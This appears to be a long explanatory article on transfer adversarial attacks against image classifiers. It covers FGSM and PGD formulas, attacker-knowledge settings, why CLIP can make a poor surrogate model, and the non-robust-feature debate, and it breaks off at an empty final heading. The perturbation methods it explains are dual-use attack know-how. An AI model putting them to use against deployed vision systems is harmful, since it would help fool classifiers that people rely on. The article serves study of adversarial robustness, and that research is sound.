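# Choosing surrogate models for transfer attacks, and why CLIP can be a poor one

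## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and CLIP

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, such as dog breeds or road signs. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, although a person would notice little or no change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which first described such pictures, also found that a relatively large fraction of them fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers or different starting weights and some trained on a completely separate set of images. Transfer attacks depend on this property, called transferability. The attacker computes the alteration, or perturbation, on a model they hold (the surrogate model) and uses it against a model they cannot inspect (the target model).

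One candidate surrogate is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP is a foundation model, meaning a model trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. *MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) reports that, despite CLIP's broad training, perturbations computed on it transfer worse than those computed on an ordinary classifier. The paper attributes this to CLIP's weak separation of neighbouring classes.

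### Computing a perturbation

Most of this literature limits the largest change to any single pixel value. With $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one, the constraint is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 16 levels.

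Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend that budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known demonstration of FGSM, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon".

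They argued that such tiny steps suffice because their effects add up. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at 16/255 the output shifts by about 9,400 times the average weight size. Random noise within the same budget has almost no such effect, because its contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

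Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each round takes a small step of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at the new point. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The final losses clustered tightly, and the team conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

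However, the angles between the perturbations that produced those near-equal losses were close to 90 degrees. Both formulas contain the surrogate's weights and nothing about the target. If many nearly perpendicular perturbations damage the surrogate equally, the attacker can't use the surrogate's loss to tell which ones would transfer to another model.

So far any wrong answer has counted as a success, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two versions of FGSM side by side, and the targeted one lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for $y$:

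$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

Targeted perturbations transfer less readily than untargeted ones. One team's entry in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) achieved untargeted success rates close to or above 90% on many undefended networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, but the team concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well. Methods have since improved, and in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), two recent targeted attacks had average success rates of 65% and 67% across seven families of target network. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The paper's default budget was 32/255, twice that of the 2018 entry.

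### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the target's weights, so they can run PGD on the target and need no surrogate. In black-box settings, the attacker lacks the weights, but authors disagree about what else the attacker lacks. The attacker in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) doesn't know the target's internals or training data, but can submit images and read the labels that come back. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, divided this kind of access into three settings, in which the attacker has a limited number of queries, sees only part of the output, or sees only labels. Zhang and colleagues instead use "black-box" for an attacker who lacks the weights and architecture but knows or can sample the kind of data the target was trained on.

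In the no-box setting, the attacker also cannot query the target or use its training data. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, took the term from earlier work and built what they believed to be the first practical attack for this setting. Their attacker has at most 20 images from two classes, and neither a large training set nor any model pre-trained on one. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) formally defines this setting and explains that the images must be few because an attacker with enough of them could train a close copy of the target, which would make withholding the training data pointless.

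Two results labelled "no-box" can assume quite different amounts of attacker knowledge. Zhang and colleagues credit their no-box setting to Li and colleagues but loosen it. Their attacker may download a fully trained surrogate such as CLIP and may use extra images, as long as none are in the target's training set. Li and colleagues treated perturbations from large pre-trained models as a comparison outside their setting, because the attacker had more than it allows. Other papers use the term even more loosely. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the "NoBox" attacker has a dataset for the target's task, though not the exact training set, and knows the family of functions to which the target belongs. Xu and colleagues call transfer attacks in general "no-box", and their attacker knows the target's complete list of class names.

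The surrogate matters most in the strict setting because the attacker has no other source of information about the target. With query access, an attacker can see that a perturbation has failed and adjust it. With the target's training data, an attacker can train a surrogate that resembles the target. A no-box attacker can do neither, and must hope that whatever fools the surrogate also fools a model trained on other images. The 2013 results make this hope reasonable, since perturbations transferred between networks that shared no training images. One proposed reason is that separately trained networks rely on the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. However, those networks were trained on different parts of one dataset, which differ much less than web captions and a company's private photographs do.

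How the attacker trains the surrogate also matters, even when the data stay the same. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on their 20 images, it overfitted and its perturbations transferred badly. They then tried an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It overfitted less but also transferred badly, which they attributed to a lack of discriminative ability, since a network can rebuild an image without telling its class from another. Transfer improved significantly when they trained the auto-encoder to output a fixed example picture of each image's class. The networks were small and the two-class task was artificial, so the result provides little direct evidence about CLIP. But it gave some experimental support to the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that a surrogate has to separate classes well, before anyone applied that idea to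 a foundation model.

### How CLIP turns an image into a class

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP as a pair of networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same dimension. CLIP scales each embedding to length 1, so the similarity $s_{ij}$ between an image embedding $v_i$ and a text embedding $t_j$ is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

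Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} - \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image $i$ is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ is much closer to its own image than to the other images. Contrastive training lowers this loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings.

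The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in cosine similarity counts, and when it is low, even a small difference can decide CLIP's answer. For an image with similarity 0.30 to one caption and 0.25 to another, the first caption is about twice as probable as the second at $\tau = 0.07$, the initial value in training. At $\tau = 0.01$, it is about 148 times as probable. Radford and colleagues let training adjust the temperature but kept it from falling below 0.01 because training otherwise became unstable.

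To classify pictures, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. The user puts each name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns the sentences into class vectors $t_1, \dots, t_C$. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) writes the resulting probabilities compactly; with $v$ for the image's embedding they are

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle v, t_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\langle v, t_j\rangle/\tau}}.$$

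CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Using the sentence template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Some class names are ambiguous without context. For example, "boxer" is a dog breed in one of the test sets, but the word could as easily mean an athlete.

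An ImageNet classifier ends in a layer of 1,000 weight vectors, trained together with the rest of the network to tell 1,000 classes apart. CLIP has no such layer. Its zero-shot classifier computes class vectors from the class names, and CLIP was never trained to choose among the classes of a particular task. Radford and colleagues compared this classifier with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. On most datasets the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points lower, which shows that the features contain information about the classes that it doesn't use.

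An attacker who wants to run FGSM or PGD on CLIP must first supply what is missing, because both formulas need a loss over classes. With the zero-shot classifier, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss works out as

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k \ne y} p_k\, \nabla_x\big(\langle v, t_k\rangle - \langle v, t_y\rangle\big).$$

The perturbation pushes the image away from its own class name and towards the wrong names, each in proportion to its current probability. The direction of the attack therefore depends on the list of names and the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the attack on the nearest wrong class, and a higher one spreads it over many. Another option is to attach a class layer to the image encoder and train it on labelled images, as Zhang and colleagues do when they fine-tune CLIP, so "CLIP as a surrogate" can mean several different models.

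### Attacking outputs or features

All the attacks described so far are output-level attacks, which raise a loss that depends on the model's final answer. A feature-level attack changes the model's internal representation of the image without using the answer. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is preferable when the target's task is unknown, because a perturbation that raises a classification loss may not affect a captioning or segmentation model. The paper's own method, which needs no labels or class names, alters the image so that its features point in a direction as different as possible from those of the clean image, at each patch and each chosen layer of CLIP's image encoder.

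Some attacks combine output-level and feature-level methods. Li and colleagues first found a direction with a class-based loss, then pushed the encoder's features further along it. For CLIP, the distinction between the two methods helps locate a fault. If output-level attacks on CLIP transferred badly but feature-level ones transferred well, the improvised class layer or the loss would be a more likely cause than the embeddings.

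### What a success rate measures

Papers report an attack's effect on the target as an attack success rate, but they compute it in different ways. Suppose a target classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 780 afterwards, and the attack corrects none of its earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues subtract accuracy under attack from clean accuracy and would report 12 points. They warn that other studies report 1 minus accuracy under attack, which here gives 22%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, likewise scores the target's answers on the perturbed images against the true labels. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, to exclude its earlier mistakes, which gives 120 out of 900, or about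 13%.

| Measure | Used by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | Zhang and colleagues | 12 points |
| Error rate under attack | *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* | 22% |
| Share of initially correct images fooled | *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* | 13.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | Li and colleagues | 78% |
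| Performance under attack divided by clean performance | Hu and colleagues | 86.7% |
| Share of images assigned to the chosen class | Xu and colleagues | Depends on which wrong answers the target gives |

The measures differ more when the target is less accurate on clean images. On a target with 70% clean accuracy, a perturbation with no effect scores 30% by the error-rate measure and zero by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Their measure can also be negative. They list −24.94 for an existing attack on satellite photographs against one adversarially trained target (a network trained on perturbed images to make it more robust), because the target classified more of the attacked images correctly than of the clean ones. The example's assumption that the attack corrected no wrong answers also matters. If the attack had corrected 20, it would have fooled 140 of the 900 images, or 15.6%, while the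 drop in accuracy stayed at 12 points.

Even where the clean accuracy makes it possible to convert between definitions of success, the papers' budgets still differ. Hu and colleagues allow 8/255, Zhang and colleagues 16/255, and Xu and colleagues 32/255 by default. When Xu and colleagues reduced their budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, success fell from 96.3% at 32/255 to 71.1% at 16/255. A difference of 25 points between two papers could therefore come from the budget alone. Comparisons between surrogates are safest within a single experiment, where the targets, images, budget and definition of success stay fixed.

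## Non-robust features and why a perturbation carries over to another model

FGSM and PGD use only the surrogate's weights, so their formulas don't explain why a perturbation should also fool a target. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the most influential explanation, that the two models share non-robust features. They argued that networks learn these fragile patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, and that networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar ones.

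### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover problems with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It might measure how furry an image looks, or something no person would notice. For $\rho > 0$, the feature is $\rho$-useful if

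$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho,$$

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. For $\gamma > 0$, it is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

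A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker who stays within the budget can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums of pixel values also applies to single features. If a feature $f$ is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w_i$, the worst perturbation that changes each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The feature is non-robust whenever that drop exceeds its usefulness.

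Nothing in ordinary training discourages a model from using such features. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case with two Gaussian classes that have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier weights the pixel values by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on any value that varies little within a class. Suppose an image has only two values, with means of ±1 and ±0.2 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The first value alone identifies the class 84% of the time and the second 98%, because the second value's means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. The best classifier gives the two values weights of 1 and 20. An image at the positive class's mean scores 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and lowering the second value by slightly more than 0.25 makes the score negative. An attacker who could change only the first value would have to lower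 it by more than 5.

The definitions have a loophole. If you add to a robust feature a term that is zero on every real image but that a tiny perturbation can change greatly, the sum predicts the label as well as before but now counts as non-robust, although nothing in the data has made it fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their framework permits similar constructions but argued that their experiments rule them out, so their case depends more on the experiments than on the definitions.

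### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain information about their target class. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, ran PGD until the network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image with that class. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on clean test images with their true labels.

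The perturbations were small, with an $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of at most 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation at this limit would change each value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list. They also ran both versions with a larger budget on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose classes are merged into nine broad groups such as "dog" and "bird".

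| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing at random among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The new network was trained without any correctly labelled pictures, so it must have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations that made the old network classify pictures as "cat".

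The random-label result may have a less interesting explanation, because the perturbations could also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slight blue tint in images pushed towards "airplane". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in this version. The next-class result is harder to explain this way. Its training images consistently pair the visible content of one class with the label of the next, so a network that learned from the visible content would call a clean dog by the next class's name. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile patterns, the result reversed, with 5.8% true labels and 65.5%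 shifted ones.

Other researchers have also found this effect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the design to medical images and reported useful non-robust features there.

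This evidence doesn't yet show that shared features cause transfer. To test that, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with the ResNet-50. They reasoned that an architecture that learns well from these images must readily pick up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinarily trained networks with the same five architectures. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the shifted-label images, and the pattern held for targeted attacks.

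This is the most direct evidence that the theory explains transfer, but it's a trend over five points, with one surrogate architecture and targets that all learned from labelled images. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures. The experiment also fixes the surrogate and varies the target, whereas an attacker choosing a surrogate has a fixed target and varies the surrogate.

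### How much of a perturbation reaches the target

A short calculation shows what "relying on the same features" means for an attacker. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the same image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss changes by about the inner product of the perturbation with the target's gradient:

$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_T.$$

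An FGSM step on the surrogate sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)$, so

$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i} \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{T,i}|.$$

The right-hand side is the rise the attacker could get with the target's own gradient. The surrogate comes closer to this the more the two gradients agree in sign, especially at the pixel values where the target's gradient is largest.

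Suppose an image has three values, and the loss gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$ for the surrogate and $(1, 1, 2)$ for the target. The surrogate's sign step is $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 0)$, which raises the surrogate's loss by $4\varepsilon$ and the target's by $2\varepsilon$, half of the possible $4\varepsilon$. The step leaves the third value unchanged because the surrogate isn't sensitive to it, but changing that value would have raised the target's loss by the other $2\varepsilon$.

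If the first entry of the target's gradient is 0 instead of 1, only the surrogate's loss depends on the first value. The same perturbation still raises the surrogate's loss by $4\varepsilon$, but $3\varepsilon$ of that comes from the first value, so the target's loss rises by only $\varepsilon$, out of a possible $3\varepsilon$. If the entry is −1, the change to the first value lowers the target's loss by $\varepsilon$, which cancels the increase from the other values.

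| Target gradient | Rise in the target's loss | Largest possible rise | Cosine with the surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 2ε | 4ε | 0.52 |
| (0, 1, 2) | ε | 3ε | 0.14 |
| (−1, 1, 2) | 0 | 4ε | −0.26 |

An attacker who sees only the surrogate can't tell these cases apart. Its loss rises by $4\varepsilon$ in all three.

The last column is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

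$$\cos(g_S, g_T) = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|_2\,\|g_T\|_2}.$$

If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length, the best step on the surrogate is in the direction of $g_S$, and the cosine equals the fraction of the largest possible rise in the target's loss that the attacker achieves. If the budget limits the change to each pixel, the cosine is only a guide. In the last row, for example, it is negative but the loss doesn't fall.

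A small cosine between two models' gradients can still matter. In a picture with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative, with any given gradient. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.05 are almost perpendicular, but a step along one raises the other model's loss about 20 times as much as a typical random step of the same length changes it.

The calculation also explains why non-robust features matter more for transfer than robust ones. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier is a weighted sum of features, and the simplest loss is minus the label times that sum. Suppose the surrogate and the target give each feature $f$ weights $w_f^S$ and $w_f^T$, and different features respond to perpendicular changes in the image. Then

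$$g_S \cdot g_T = \sum_f w_f^S\, w_f^T\, \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2.$$

A feature that only one model uses does not help a perturbation transfer. A shared feature helps more if it responds steeply to small changes in the image, and that steepness also makes the feature easy to reverse. Two models could agree on every robust feature, and so classify the same pictures correctly, while their gradients had little in common.

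This assumes that the loss is close to linear around the image, which is reasonable for a tiny step but rough at 16/255. PGD also recomputes the surrogate's gradient at each step, so the two models' gradients have to be similar along the whole path. Ilyas and colleagues also note that some adversarial examples violate this local linearity, and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Even with a higher loss, the target model misclassifies the image only if some wrong class scores above the right one. In a targeted attack it has to be a particular wrong class, so the two models' gradients must be similar for that class, which is one reason to expect targeted perturbations to transfer less readily.

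### Perturbations that do not transfer

If every adversarial example worked by reversing features of the data, it should be hard to find one that fools a single network and no other. Nakkiran found a way to make them reliably. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the surrogate $f$, and ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. He then ran PGD to lower a combined loss:

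$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x', y)\big].$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class $y$. In terms of gradients, the second term cancels the part of the perturbation that would also affect the other networks and leaves the part that works only on $f$. Nakkiran tested the resulting perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that he had not used to construct them, and counted an attack as successful only if that network predicted $t$. He also repeated the next-class version of the relabelling experiment with these perturbations.

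| Perturbation | Success on the surrogate | Success on a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, pixel budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The special perturbations fooled the surrogate almost every time but hardly ever transferred. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned to match their visible content to the shifted labels, and it learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations. With perturbations under the pixel budget, the network gave the shifted label for 75.9% of clean images. Nakkiran concluded that adversarial examples can be features or bugs, depending on how one searches for them.

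He also gave a case where the data seem to have no fragile direction. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The ResNet was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting. This may bear on the use of early-stopped networks as surrogates.

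These results refute the idea that all adversarial examples come from features of the data, but Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed this. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the same ones that failed to transfer, and that Nakkiran's result falls on the trend line of their five-architecture plot. Their reply is convincing for the choice of a surrogate, because transfer disappeared when Nakkiran's experiment removed what the networks had in common.

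It leaves open how much of an ordinary attack relies on bugs specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by training four more copies of the attacked ResNet-50 from different random starts. For each successful perturbation, they measured how far the copies' average output moved, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies' output barely changed, so the perturbation exploited a bug in one network. If the score is near 1, their output changed much as it would if the image had changed class.

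At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10. The proportion fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Transfer studies usually allow 8/255 or more, so at those budgets PGD finds mostly shared patterns without special effort. But the copies had the same architecture and training data as the attacked network, and the attacker had the most favourable surrogate possible. A pattern that all five share could still be absent from a target that learned differently.

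### When the two models learned in different ways

All the networks discussed so far learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are still useful to models trained by other methods. This matters when CLIP is the surrogate because it learned by contrastive training, while many potential targets learned from class labels.

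They compared supervised learning with three methods that need no labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method, pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of one picture and pushes those of other pictures away. MAE, a masked-modelling method, hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Following another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, they altered each training image slightly until a supervised network represented it like a different image, then gave it that image's label. They trained a network on these images with each method, added a linear classifier, and tested it on ordinary photographs. The table gives each method's accuracy as a fraction of its accuracy when trained on natural images. For comparison, it also includes results for images built from the features of an adversarially trained network.

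| Features in the training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked modelling | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| Non-robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Robust, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Robust features kept most of their usefulness under every learning method tested, while non-robust features did so only under supervised learning. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

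That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. A contrastive or masked model learns its representation without the new labels, so where the faint pattern and the visible picture disagree, it has no training signal that the faint pattern will matter later. A low score shows that these methods don't pick up a supervised network's patterns from such images, but a contrastive model trained on natural images, where both kinds of feature agree, might still learn them.

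In a reverse experiment, which is closer to CLIP's situation as a surrogate, Li, Wang and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive model and trained new CIFAR-10 models on them. Contrastive training reached 60.0% accuracy on clean images, but supervised training reached only 18.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Starting from real images instead of noise gave 41.8% and 22.2%. Supervised training had labels in this version, but still gained little from these features.

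They also tested attacks directly, at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. They gave each encoder a linear classifier and attacked them all through the same classification loss. In this experiment, transfer depended much more on how a model was trained than on its architecture. Perturbations transferred well between a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture.

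Part of the gap comes from the loss the attacker chooses. When Li, Wang and colleagues made perturbations with the contrastive training loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. It fell to 59.8% when they removed the random image alterations and the additional layer after the encoder, both part of the contrastive set-up. When they dropped the contrastive loss and pushed the perturbed image's embedding away from the clean one's, accuracy fell to 33.2%. The contrastive attack therefore did much less damage than a feature-level attack could, and Li, Wang and colleagues say that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

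These models were also small and trained on small photographs, and the contrastive one used no text. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which often name the objects pictured, so its training signal may be closer to class labels than SimCLR's. The results make it plausible that CLIP and an ordinary classifier rely on different fragile patterns, but they don't prove it.

### Replies and rival accounts from 2025 and 2026

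Recent work has answered Li, Wang and colleagues mostly on robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a "robust" training set containing only the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated this with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and accuracy under attack dropped from 15.7% to 3.7%. They took this as evidence that the data alone can't explain the vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found a similar weakness, with 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. However, most of the successful perturbations at that budget also affected other networks trained on the same robust images. They concluded that ordinary training had created new non-robust features from the robust images. This defends the feature theory on robustness, but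 it doesn't explain why perturbations transfer so poorly between training methods.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed a different mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share directions in its internal space, which is called superposition. Features that share directions normally interfere with each other only slightly, but an attacker can weakly activate many unrelated features at once so that their combined interference activates a feature that isn't in the input. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, vulnerability rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. The evidence from ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet is indirect because no one can yet control superposition in a real network.

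On this account, the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. The account could also be consistent with poor transfer between training methods. Two networks might learn similar features but pack them together differently, so a perturbation that exploited interference between features in one network would not exploit the interference in the other. Gorton and Lewis didn't measure transfer, so this is a conjecture. If it's right, a surrogate would need to share some of the target's arrangement of features as well as the features themselves.

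*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives newer evidence that non-robust patterns depend on the picture around them. The paper covers ImageNet images that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right, about 4.3% of the validation set. Removing fine detail from these images corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's answers, but transplanting that detail onto other pictures reproduced the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The 31.8% may overstate the role of misleading detail, because the network got all of these images wrong to begin with, so any change to them could only improve its score. The transplant result doesn't have this problem. It suggests that a surrogate and a target have to respond alike to a pattern in the particular image under attack, and that a general sensitivity to fine texture isn't enough.

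### What the theory predicts about surrogates

The feature theory predicts that attacks will transfer well from a surrogate that relies on the same fragile patterns as the target, which is most likely when the two models learned from similar data with a similar objective. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attacks are close to the ideal case, since they were transferred between identical architectures trained on the same images. Although these attacks were targeted, they produced the intended wrong answer 52% and 82% of the time.

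A surrogate may recognise many of the target's images and still produce attacks that transfer poorly. In the earlier two-value example, a surrogate trained on data where the second value carried no information would learn to use only the first. It would still classify 84% of the target's images correctly. With the perturbation's overall length limited to 0.3, its attack would lower the target's score for an image at the class mean by only 0.3, from 5 to 4.7. A surrogate that used the values as the target does would lower the score by 6 and change the target's answer. CLIP's broad training could have a similar effect. If matching captions led it to rely mainly on patterns shared by photographs, drawings and screenshots, it might classify the target's images well but miss the narrow patterns the target depends on. It could also have learned those narrow patterns, and we can't tell which happened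 from the theory alone.

The theory also helps test the explanation in *MF-CLIP* that CLIP transfers poorly because it separates neighbouring classes weakly. Multiplying the surrogate's gradient by ten doesn't change its sign, so a sign step gives the same perturbation. Weak separation can therefore hurt transfer only if the gradient also points in the wrong direction. If fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images improves transfer, it may do so by teaching CLIP fragile patterns that classifiers trained on labels also use, with the wider separation between classes only a side effect.

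## What makes one classifier a better surrogate than another

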